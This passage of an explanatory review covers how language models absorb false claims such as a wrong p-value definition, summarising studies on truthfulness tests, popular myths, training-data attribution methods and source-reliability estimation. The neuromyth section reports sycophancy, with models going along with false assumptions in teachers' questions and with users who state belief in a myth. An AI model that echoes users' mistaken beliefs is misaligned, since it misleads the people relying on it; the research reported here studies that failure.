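Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, looked for this advantage by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the mistakes were random, and in another a single false rule produced all the mistakes for each type of problem. Krestnikov then calculated the correct solution's share of the probability:

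share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(each possible wrong solution)].

A model that only reproduced the proportions in its training text would score 50%. When the mistakes were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, a modest preference for correct solutions that smaller models did not show on this corpus. When the mistakes followed a consistent false rule, the preference disappeared. The 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where the right and wrong solutions had the same length.

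Even when random mistakes outnumbered correct solutions, models gave the correct ones more probability than their frequency would predict. With four random mistakes for every correct solution, the correct one received 36.1% of the probability rather than 20%. When the mistakes followed a consistent false rule, models preferred the false solution more often as it became more frequent. They preferred it in 72% of pairs when the rule supplied 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it supplied 80%.

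Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast, and it also appeared in part with ordinary prose. Krestnikov changed names throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, turning every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of true and altered text preferred the true version no more often than chance. The one exception to the pattern was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a solution. Under that rule, models gave the correct version 55.6% of the probability, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

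The reason for the advantage is also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper claimed that models resist a false system more strongly when it takes longer to describe. Krestnikov withdrew that claim after finding that the original measure compared the correct solution with only one wrong solution at a time. When there are many possible mistakes, each gets a small share of the probability, so the correct solution is more probable than any one of them even if the model has no preference for the truth.

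Many student mistakes resemble the false rules more than the random errors. A model can learn to cancel matching digits, as in 16/64, and apply the same procedure to new fractions. The wrong definition of the p-value is equally consistent, because it leads to the same kind of wrong conclusion for any p-value.

### Which version a model favours

Style can also affect which of two conflicting facts a model favours. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on contradictory biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had five biographies in one style and five in another that gave different facts. Afterward, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version in 63.9% of comparisons, and than the social-media version in 60.7%. It gave well-spelled text a higher probability than misspelled text in 59.5%.

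Li and colleagues suggest that models learn to favour text with features common in text that agrees with other sources. In a further experiment, they attributed statements to invented newspapers, and the model came to favour the newspapers whose other statements agreed with the majority. This preference could make a model less likely to repeat mistakes from a hastily typed homework answer. It gives less protection against mistakes in the chi-square handout, because the handout is well spelled, formal and mostly correct.

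The 71% in the handout example assumes that a model tracks style perfectly, and the same study suggests that real models may fall well short of that. When Li and colleagues wrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the model still favoured the newspaper facts over the novel facts in 64.8% of comparisons, and the style of the prompt made no significant difference. However, these were short sentences about invented people, and a long handout might give a model stronger cues.

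### TruthfulQA and the persona account

The idea that models repeat popular mistakes predates ChatGPT. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced a test for "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers a model gives because people often write them. The largest models of the time were much less truthful than humans on this test, and *TruthfulQA* argued that making models bigger was unlikely to solve the problem.

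*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation of how a model might still separate true from false. Reliable writers tend to share features, such as a formal style, and so do unreliable ones. A model could learn to recognize these groups, which the researchers called personas, and continue a text as a member of the same group would. The researchers could predict better than chance whether a model's answer would be truthful from its internal activity alone while it processed the question. Training the model on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated ones from 39% to 74%, according to an automatic judge.

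This supports the view that later training can correct many errors without a separate correction for each. But the improvement on a different set of misconceptions was only from 54.2% to 59.4%, within the margin of error. Joshi and colleagues also noted that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may partly have learned to deny things.

Their arithmetic experiment is less reassuring about study pages. They trained small models on equations from simulated writers, some of whom usually used the correct meaning of every operator and others a false one. The models could generalize a writer's reliability to operators they had not seen that writer use. This worked much less well when each writer was reliable on some operators but not others. The chi-square handout is a mixed source of this kind, correct about expected counts and degrees of freedom but wrong about the p-value.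 If a model infers the handout's reliability from its correct parts, those parts will make the wrong definition more credible.

TruthfulQA is no longer a good measure of how much of the problem remains. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that contemporary models approach the human baseline on the two-choice version released in 2025. Namjoo and colleagues also found that a simple classifier picked the correct answer 68.9% of the time without seeing the questions. It used six features of the wording, such as length and hedging, and the number of negations mattered most. They have released a subset of 476 questions with most of these clues removed.

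### Recent models and popular myths

Tests on other misconceptions also show progress, though it varies by subject. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, asked four models whether 50 statements from popular psychology were true. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Llama 4 model accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. Two human samples had accepted 63% and 51%. A few items are debatable, such as the claim that psychiatric labels stigmatize and harm people, so rejecting every statement might not be correct.

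However, the models could still reproduce the myths. Koopman and Zuccon had them write passages supporting the myths, then asked about each myth again with its passage in the prompt. Acceptance rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, but fell to 4% for Llama 4. Putting "I truly believe" before a myth also tended to raise acceptance.

Models are not always better than people at rejecting false claims. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared three models with people living in Spain on a questionnaire that included 18 autism myths, and the models endorsed more of the myths than the people did. The researchers recruited participants through social media, university networks and community contacts, so the group may have known more about autism than the general public.

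The most relevant results for education concern neuromyths, false beliefs about the brain and learning. *Neuromyths in Education* (Dekker, Lee and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 242 teachers in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands about them. *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 on the same myths and four others. It also built each myth into a question a teacher might ask, such as a request for teaching resources for "visual learners", and recorded whether the model pointed out the false assumption.

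| Form of the question | Errors on neuromyths |
|---|---|
| Plain statement to judge | 26–27% |
| Teacher's question containing the myth | 51–66% |
| Same question, with a request to correct unsupported assumptions | 14–24% |

Educators typically accept 40–60% of such myths. The last row shows that the models could usually produce the correct information, so missing knowledge does not explain most of their errors on the teacher's questions. Asking them for an answer based on scientific evidence helped only slightly.

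These results fit the handout example, since pages about resources for visual learners are probably written as if the myth were true. Richter and colleagues instead attribute the results to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Researchers could distinguish them by giving the model an unfinished worksheet that contains the myth, with no user to agree with. If the errors were just as common, imitation of similar pages would be the better explanation.

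### Questions about the p-value

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, argue that models will usually give mainstream scientific answers because the mainstream dominates technical text on the internet. This is a good reason to expect correct answers on most technical subjects, but it applies less well to the p-value, because so many textbooks and teachers repeat the mistake.

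Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil (2025), in *Better ask ChatGPT?!*, tested GPT-4 and two Llama 3.1 models on 26 misinterpretations taken from Greenland and colleagues, whose list includes the handout's error. The models correctly rejected 97% of the statements when the prompt explained that they concerned significance testing, but 73% when it asked only whether each statement was true or false. For the 15 statements about single p-values, the rejection rate without the explanation was 82%.

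Because every statement was false, a model that always answered "false" would have scored 100%. The explanations are therefore more informative. Only 85% were fully correct with the better prompt, and 54% with the bare one. The smallest model rejected all 26 statements with the better prompt but gave a fully correct explanation for only 21.

McShane and colleagues tested models for a related habit, treating a p-value of 0.05 as a sharp boundary between an effect and no effect. They described a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on one drug and 44% on another, and asked which drug was more likely to help a new patient. They varied the p-value and put each version of the question to 12 models 100 times. All five ChatGPT models responded differently when the p-value was 0.049 than when it was 0.051, although the evidence is nearly identical. Adding the American Statistical Association's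 principles to the prompt did not help, even though one of them warns against this mistake. McShane and colleagues think that models learned the habit from researchers' writing, but they did not trace it to any training text.

Those trials took place in August and September 2024. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, had the same problem. Newer models have done well on at least one complete analysis. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Statistical Software?*, Staudt (2026) gave seven models survey data on kick-scooter riding and knee pain in 134 children. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all chose the chi-square test and received one of the top two grades for interpreting the result. Their p-value was 0.07 instead of the statistical software's 0.12 because they omitted a correction the software applies to small tables. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly found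 that current models differ more in how reliably they apply statistical concepts than in which concepts they use.

A model can interpret one test correctly and still give the wrong definition of the p-value in another context. Researchers could test for this by asking a current model for the definition in a plain question, then having it complete the chi-square handout from the point where the definition begins, repeating each prompt many times. Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a study that put each of more than 700 research hypotheses to ChatGPT ten times. Repetition matters because a wrong answer that appears in three replies out of ten may disappear at a lower temperature, while one that appears in nine out of ten will become more common. No known study has compared the two kinds of prompt for the p-value.

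## Tracing a wrong answer to the pages behind it

Suppose a model defines the p-value as the probability that a result is due to chance, and a developer wants to know which pages are responsible. Text search can show which pages contain the wrong definition. A gradient-based estimate can suggest which pages made the model more likely to give it. Only retraining the model without those pages can show whether its answer would have been different.

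These methods can give different results. If 300 flashcard sets contain the same wrong definition, a search can find all of them, and each may have raised the definition's probability a little. Removing one set would change almost nothing because the other 299 remain, but removing all 300 might correct the answer.

Some wrong answers don't come from any page. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows mathematically that pretraining produces errors even when every statement in the training text is true. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong right after pretraining. So a search that finds no source for a wrong answer may not have missed one.

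### Text search

BM25, a ranking formula from the 1990s, is still a standard way to search text. It scores a document by the words it shares with the query:

score = Σ *w* × *f*(*k* + 1) / [*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *b* × length / average length)].

The sum runs over the words in the query. For each word, *f* is the number of times it occurs in the document and *w* is a weight that is larger for rare words. In a simple version, *w* is the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. Among a million pages, a word found on 1,000 of them has a weight of 6.9 and a word found on half of them has a weight of 0.7. The settings *k* and *b* limit the effects of repetition and page length. With *k* at 1.2 and a page of average length, ten occurrences of a word add less than twice as much to the score as one does.

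BM25 can give similar scores to pages that make a definitional error and pages that correct it. A page that warns students that a p-value is *not* the probability that a result is due to chance has almost the same words as a page that says it is, and the word "not" is so common that it hardly affects the score. Someone has to read the results to separate the errors from the corrections.

OLMoTrace instead looks for exact matches between a model's answer and its training text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

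1. Find every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. No stretch can run past the end of a sentence.
2. Keep the most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To judge how unusual a stretch is, the software multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
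4. Merge overlapping stretches, and merge excerpts that come from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer as the query.

The software looks up phrases in a sorted index of the training text, much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. For an average answer, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds. Most of the pretraining documents come with a link to the original web page, so an investigator can check whether the source is a study page.

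The filter in the second step could easily discard the wrong definition of the p-value, because the definition consists of common words. If five tokens each make up a thousandth of the corpus, the product of their frequencies is 10⁻¹⁵. For three tokens that each make up a millionth, the product is 10⁻¹⁸, so the software would keep the three-token phrase first. Even if the definition passed the filter, the user would see only ten of the 300 flashcard sets and would have to query the index directly to count all the copies.

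Exact matching also fails when people change the wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of seven tokens, but its ranking score was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than the rival's on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupts the match. A reworded flashcard is hard to trace for the same reason. Liu and colleagues also caution against treating a matching document as evidence for the answer.

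### Gradient-based influence

Influence functions estimate how a model's answer would change if a training document had slightly more weight. One common form is

influence = ∇*L*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here *q* is the query, meaning the user's question together with the wrong answer, and *z* is a training document. *L* is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability.

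- ∇*L*(*q*) is the gradient of the query's loss. It is a list with one number for each parameter in the model, and each number gives the rate at which the loss on the wrong answer would rise if that parameter increased.
- ∇*L*(*z*) is the same kind of list for the training document. Training moves the parameters against this gradient, so if the two lists are similar, training on the document also makes the wrong answer more probable.
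- *H* is the Hessian, a table that describes how sharply the loss over the whole corpus curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, *H*⁻¹, reduces the document's effect on parameters that the rest of the corpus fixes firmly and increases its effect on the others.

Leaving out the Hessian can reverse the sign of the influence, as an example with two parameters shows. Suppose the query's gradient is (2, 1), the document's gradient is (3, −1), and the inverse Hessian multiplies the first parameter's contribution by 0.1 and the second's by 2. The influence is 2 × 0.1 × 3 + 1 × 2 × (−1) = −1.4, so the document made the wrong answer less likely. Without the Hessian, the result would be 6 − 1 = 5, which would suggest that the document made the wrong answer more likely.

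For a model with 8 billion parameters, the full Hessian would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. A simpler method called TracIn leaves out the Hessian and adds up the products of the two gradients at several points in training.

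### Finding the fact and moving the prediction

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, created the first benchmark for this task. They identified facts that the language model mT5 could not produce, fine-tuned it on sentences that stated them, and tested whether each tracing method could find those sentences. A method scored 1 on a question if it ranked a correct sentence first, 1/2 if its highest-ranked correct sentence came second, 1/3 if third, and so on.

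BM25 scored 0.78 on average, even though it uses no information from the model. TracIn scored 0.62 at best on its own and 0.68 when combined with a comparison of the model's internal representations. These scores overstate how well the influence methods work, because those methods had to rank only a small set of candidates that always included the correct sentences.

The order reversed when the facts were invented and the wording varied, with TracIn scoring 1.00 and BM25 scoring 0.88. The same thing could appear as "entity-4" in one sentence and "IV-entity" in another. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that influence methods did worse on real facts partly because the model had already learned some of them in pretraining, which left little signal in the gradients.

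In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google DeepMind later tested influence tracing on a full pretraining corpus. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, which has about 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient of each passage to 65,536 numbers, but the compressed gradients for the corpus still take up 87 terabytes.

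They tested each method in two ways on 5,415 facts. The first test measured whether the method found text that stated the fact, using the same ranking score as Akyürek and colleagues. For the second, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the answer rose. They ran both tests on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and again on all of C4.

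| Method | Ranking score, Wikipedia | Rise in probability, Wikipedia | Ranking score, C4 | Rise in probability, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko, which compares meanings | 0.620 | 0.31% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |
| Sentences known to state the fact | – | 0.52% | – | – |

BM25 was much better at finding text that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the prediction more. They even changed it more than sentences known to state the fact. Many of them seem to have supplied general associations rather than the fact itself. When the question was where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. It doesn't mention Shumye's death, but it may help a model associate the name with Ethiopia and guess Addis Ababa, which is correct.

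TrackStar's ranking scores improved as models grew and trained on more text, so the passages that influenced a model and those that stated the fact became more alike. The two kinds of passages still differed considerably in the largest model.

Chang and colleagues also used TrackStar on 1,592 questions the model got wrong. For 28.5% of these, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, and many of those answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key had "comedian", and he is both. Most of the other influential passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests the model was guessing.

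The 28.5% probably understates how many wrong answers appear somewhere in C4. Even for correct answers, TrackStar found a supporting passage in its top ten only 51.5% of the time. The questions were about individual people and places, and when the training data contains little about them, a model's answer is a guess. The wrong definition of the p-value is common in print, so a page that states it is much more likely to exist than one that states a wrong guess about a person or place.

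### Errors on many pages

Results from later tests differ on which method is best. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, then tried to trace its harmful answers to the harmful examples. The influence method DataInf identified the right kind of example 92.5% of the time when half of the data was harmful. When only 8% was harmful, DataInf succeeded 7.3% of the time, while comparing the model's internal representations succeeded 97.7% of the time. The researchers blame errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether training had settled, and the assumption that a change in parameters produces a matching change in behaviour.

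In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that no method performed best on every task. They also pointed out that earlier fact-tracing tests favoured methods that match words, because the question and its source often shared the same phrases.

One reason for the conflicting results is that the tests differed in several ways at once. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore varied one property at a time. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, and changed the number of documents that stated each fact. An influence method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but fewer than 10% when each appeared in 50. The share found by another influence method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 still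 performed well because the invented names gave it distinctive words to match. Comparing internal representations, which had worked well on harmful examples, worked poorly throughout.

This makes systematic errors harder to trace, because the errors a model is most likely to learn are also the ones that appear on the most pages.

Part of the problem lies in the loss. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the next token, the usual loss is −log *p*. Yu and colleagues replaced it with −log[*p*/(1 − *p*)] when calculating influence. The two gradients are related by

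∇(−log *p*) = (1 − *p*) ∇(−log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]).

If the model gives the word "chance" a probability of 0.99, the usual gradient is only 1% as large as the new one. So the usual method gives almost no weight to words the model has learned well, which may include the erroneous ones. Averaging over a whole document dilutes the evidence further, so Yu and colleagues also tried using only the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents for each fact, the two changes together raised the share of correct documents found by a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%.

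The new loss also helped with real facts. Yu and colleagues took the data of Akyürek and colleagues, removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest, and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 40% with the new loss and by 8% with the old method, so the new ranking was much better at finding the documents that affected accuracy. Both tests used fine-tuning, and it is not yet known how well the improvement carries over to a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens.

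A tracing method must also distinguish a page that contains the error from a similar page that does not. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented subjects and continued pretraining nine models on the articles. They asked these nine models about the articles and tried to find the source of each answer. The candidate sources included decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but deleted or changed the facts needed for the answer.

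The best of 11 text-matching methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question, placed a correct source in its top ten 37.3% of the time. A ranking model trained partly on decoys raised this to 52.2%. The rate rose from 55.7% to 77.2% for plain questions and from 12.0% to 17.7% for indirect ones. The comparison did not include BM25 or any influence method.

Correct pages about the p-value are natural decoys for wrong ones, so training the ranking model on decoys might help here too. But that model learned from answers whose sources the researchers already knew, and nobody has a list of answers and their sources for a real corpus. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier add that a high rank does not show that a document caused an answer.

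### Changing the pages and repeating the training

Researchers can find out what a model would have answered without certain pages by changing those pages and repeating part of its pretraining. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues did this in *Rewriting History* (2025) with OLMo 2 models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose training data and saved checkpoints are public. They chose questions that a model learned to answer during a particular stretch of training and looked for relevant documents in that stretch. They replaced these with unrelated documents, restarted training from the checkpoint just before the stretch, and kept the rest of the data in the same order.

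For simple facts, such as which country a place is in, the researchers replaced documents that mentioned both halves of the fact, which made up 0.5–4.7% of the documents in a stretch. Accuracy fell but was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if the model had always picked the most common answer. The models stopped learning the facts only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either half, or 17–44% of the documents.

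They also tested harder multiple-choice questions, including exam-style science questions from a set called SciQ. This time they used BM25 to choose 1,000 documents for each question. In a separate experiment, they took questions that the model would normally learn in the next stretch and moved the relevant documents forward. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Question set | Accuracy, original run | Accuracy, relevant documents removed | Accuracy on later questions, original run | Accuracy on later questions, relevant documents added |
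|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 14.9% | 34.5% |
| SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 11.9% | 59.4% |

BM25 uses nothing from the model, but the documents it found clearly mattered as a group. After they were removed, accuracy was still well above the 25–28% that always choosing the most common answer would give, so they did not account for all of the learning. Nadkarni and colleagues found that many of the matched documents did not contain enough information to answer the question, so better matching might find documents that account for more of it.

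Identical training runs gave slightly different results, which the researchers attribute to splitting the work among many processors, so they ran each version three to five times. In the experiment on simple facts, they also checked questions they had not targeted, and accuracy on those barely changed.

This method gives the strongest evidence of a cause, but it takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traced how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours to check its attributions by retraining. Removing documents one at a time from a large corpus and retraining each time would be impossible in practice, so researchers have to test groups of pages.

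### A study advisor with errors in its training data

No known research has traced a model's error to real study pages. The nearest case is an AI advisor for students who want to study abroad. Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, built it by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 2,274 conversations written by Gemini 1.0 Pro. Nobody had checked the conversations for accuracy.

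Hosen put the same 50 questions to the advisor and the original model and had another AI choose the better answers in a blind comparison. It chose the original model's answer on 46% of the questions and the advisor's on 18%. Hosen then checked the most sensitive disagreements against official sources and found four confident errors by the advisor on questions that the original model had answered correctly. Hosen reports that all four types of error also appeared in the training conversations.

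| Advisor's error | Related error in the training data |
|---|---|
| International students in Australia can get Medicare, the public health cover, after six months | They may be eligible after 12 months |
| Stanford offers a Bachelor of Medicine | Oxford offers a degree under that name |
| Certain named scholarships exist for Brazilians in Bangladesh | Commonwealth Scholarships include Brazil, which is not in the Commonwealth |
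| Harvard Medical School requires GRE scores | Harvard Medical School has a master's in data science, with invented entry requirements |

The Medicare match is the closest. Both statements wrongly make eligibility depend on length of stay, though they give different periods. The Harvard match is the loosest, because the two statements share only the school and a false entry requirement.

Loose matches are weak evidence when errors are common. Hosen had an AI judge check 40 training answers, and it found errors in 28–40% of them, depending on how strictly it counted. At the lower rate, about 1,600 of the roughly 5,900 answers in the training data would contain an error. A search for an error similar to any given mistake would therefore often succeed, even if the advisor had made up the mistake rather than learned it from the data.

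A hypothetical example shows how much the closeness of the match matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the advisor learned an error from its training data, and that a search would certainly find a match if it did. If a loose match would turn up 80% of the time even when the advisor had not learned the error there, finding one raises the probability only to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8), or about 56%. If an exact match would turn up by coincidence only 5% of the time, finding one raises it to about 95%. Hosen could have estimated the rate of coincidence by searching the training data for mistakes that the advisor did not make.

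The comparison with the original model is better evidence, since it suggests that fine-tuning introduced the errors. But the training conversations are full of specific requirements and figures, so the advisor may have learned a general habit of supplying such details, whether or not it had the information. Hosen proposes comparing the two models on questions whose related training answers are all correct, which could help separate these explanations. If the advisor also gets more of those questions wrong than the original model does, false statements in the training data cannot be the whole explanation.

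### A study of one definition

A study of the p-value could combine these methods. It would need a model with public training data and checkpoints, such as OLMo 2, and a stretch of pretraining in which the model assigns increasing probability to the wrong definition.

Researchers would collect pages from that stretch, using exact searches for several wordings of the definition and BM25 for paraphrases. People would then label each page by whether it states the wrong definition as fact, gives the correct one, warns against the mistake or does none of these, and note whether it is a study page. A random sample of other pages that mention p-values would show how many wrong definitions the search had missed.

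The researchers would then train the model on several versions of the same stretch. Simply deleting the pages with errors would be a poor test, because the model would also lose correct material about p-values and might answer differently for that reason. It would be better to replace only the definition with a neutral sentence of similar length about p-values. The versions would be:

| Version | Change | Expected result if study pages contribute to the error |
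|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Usual error rate |
| Wrong study pages | Replace the wrong definitions on study pages | Fewer errors |
| Wrong pages elsewhere | Replace the same number of wrong definitions on other pages | Shows whether study pages matter more or less than other sources |
| Correct study pages | Replace the same number of correct definitions on study pages | No improvement, and perhaps more errors |
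| Reworded study pages | Reword the same number of correct definitions without changing their meaning | Little or no change |
| All wrong pages | Replace every wrong definition the search found | The largest reduction in errors |

The version with correct study pages is an essential control. If replacing correct definitions reduced the model's error as much as replacing wrong ones, the errors on the pages would not explain the improvement. The reworded version tests whether editing the pages has an effect of its own.

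After each run, the researchers would compare the probabilities the model assigns to the correct and wrong definitions in many wordings. The prompts would include plain questions and unfinished handouts. Questions about other terms, such as the standard deviation, would show whether the changes had also affected the model's wider knowledge of statistics.

The number of runs depends on how much the results vary by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* percentage points at the usual 0.05 threshold, each version needs about

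15.7 × *s*² / *d*²

runs, where *s* is the standard deviation between identical runs. If *s* is 3 points and *d* is 5, that is about six runs for each version, or 36 in all. If *s* is 6, it is about 23 runs for each version. In the experiments by Nadkarni and colleagues that removed documents, *s* ranged from less than 1 point to more than 6.

A short stretch may contain too few of the relevant pages. If the corpus had 3,000 pages with the wrong definition and the stretch covered 1% of the corpus, researchers could change only about 30 of them. They could move pages in from the rest of the corpus, but the errors would then be much more concentrated than in the original training. A positive result would show that study pages can teach a model the wrong definition, but not that they taught it to the original model. A longer stretch would come closer to showing whether they did, but would take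 much more computing.

The researchers might also find that replacing the wrong definitions on study pages alone or on other pages alone doesn't reduce the error, but replacing them on both does. In that case, either group of pages would be enough to sustain the error by itself.

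## Estimating how reliable a source is

People can read and label every page in a study of one definition, but a developer who wants to give reliable pages more weight across a whole corpus has to estimate source reliability with far less checking. The estimate can be based on a source's authority, its record on checked claims, its agreement with other sources, or signs of reliability in the text.

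### Four kinds of evidence

Authority is easy to use as a sign of reliability, because a web address or a publisher's name may be enough to judge it. *Structured Relevance Assessment for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) describes a system that finds documents for a language model and grades their sources by preset rules, from A (highly reliable) to E (unreliable). It combines the grade with a measure of how well each document matches the question. A psychology textbook would keep its high grade even on a page that misdefines statistical significance.

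A track record measures reliability more directly. If a person checks *m* claims from a source and finds *k* of them right, the obvious estimate is *k*/*m*. The drawback is that the person has to check many claims, because a short record can mislead. A source that is right 70% of the time will pass five checks out of five about 17% of the time.

A source's reliability can be estimated from how well it agrees with other sources, without checking its claims. *CrEst* (2025) converts documents on the same question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and rates a document as more credible the closer its list is to most of the others. A correct page among many wrong ones would get a low rating.

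Spelling, tone and other signs in the text can be checked even when nobody knows who wrote a page, but the chi-square handout would pass most such checks. In a small experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a language model judged how trustworthy documents were before using them to rewrite its answers to TruthfulQA. Its score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Adding up independent sources

Once a developer has estimates of reliability, there is a simple rule for combining them. On a yes-or-no claim, a source that is right with probability *p* adds

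log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

to the side it supports, and the side with the larger total wins. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit the rule to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under certain conditions. The sources must err independently, their reliabilities must be known, and the two answers must be equally likely beforehand.

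The rule follows from the ratio *p*/(1 − *p*), which is the probability that the source gives an answer if that answer is right, divided by the probability if it is wrong. For independent sources these ratios multiply, so their logarithms add. A handout with a reliability of 0.7 adds 0.85 to the sum, and a reference work with a reliability of 0.95 adds 2.94.

| Handouts that contradict the reference | Handouts' total | Reference's total | Winner | Probability the winner is right |
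|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent | 2.54 | 2.94 | Reference | 60% |
| Four independent | 3.39 | 2.94 | Handouts | 61% |
| Four copies of one handout | 0.85 | 2.94 | Reference | 89% |

A developer who mistakes the four copies for independent handouts will give their answer a probability of 61% when it should be 11%.

A source with a reliability of 0.5 adds nothing, and one below 0.5 counts against the answer it supports. If all the sources are equally reliable and better than chance, the rule becomes an ordinary majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves the same result for combining the answers of language models.

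Short track records are also a problem, because a source that passes five checks out of five has an estimated reliability of 1, which gives it infinite weight. One remedy is to treat every reliability as equally likely before the checks, which changes the estimate to (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 2). Five out of five then gives 6/7 and a weight of 1.79. Berend and Kontorovich also analyse a more cautious weight, *k*/*m* − 1/2, for sources with very few checks, but it makes less use of an outstanding source. If the records matched the true reliabilities, three handouts would have a combined weight of 0.60 and outweigh the reference at 0.45.

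### Truth discovery

Truth discovery estimates the reliability of sources and the truth of their claims together. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe it as a way to combine conflicting information by estimating how reliable each source is. A typical method works as follows:

1. Give every source the same reliability, such as 0.8.
2. For each question, use these reliabilities to calculate the probability of each answer.
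3. Set each source's new reliability to the average probability of the answers it gave.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

Suppose pages A, B and C answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. They all agree on six, while on the other four A and B give one answer and C gives the opposite. With the log-odds rule, the first two rounds are:

| Round | Probability of A and B's answer to a disputed question | New reliability of A and B | New reliability of C |
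|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The majority gains weight for having been the majority, which makes its answers look more certain in the next round.

An early method of this kind came from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates when nobody knows the true answers. In their data, five anaesthetists graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. The model gives each patient an unknown true grade and each anaesthetist a table of error rates. The probability that a patient's true grade is *k* is proportional to

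π*ₖ* × ∏ θ*ⱼ*(*k*, *yⱼ*),

where π*ₖ* is the share of patients with true grade *k*, and θ*ⱼ*(*k*, *yⱼ*) is the probability that anaesthetist *j* gives the observed grade *yⱼ* to such a patient. The method then recalculates the error tables from these probabilities and repeats.

In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) fitted a newer version of the model to the same data. They estimated that the first anaesthetist gave grade 1 to 86% of the patients whose true grade was 1, and grade 2 to about 10% of them. For 40 of the 45 patients, the model gave one grade a probability close to 1. Pullin and colleagues warn that the original fitting method tends to give overconfident results and often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

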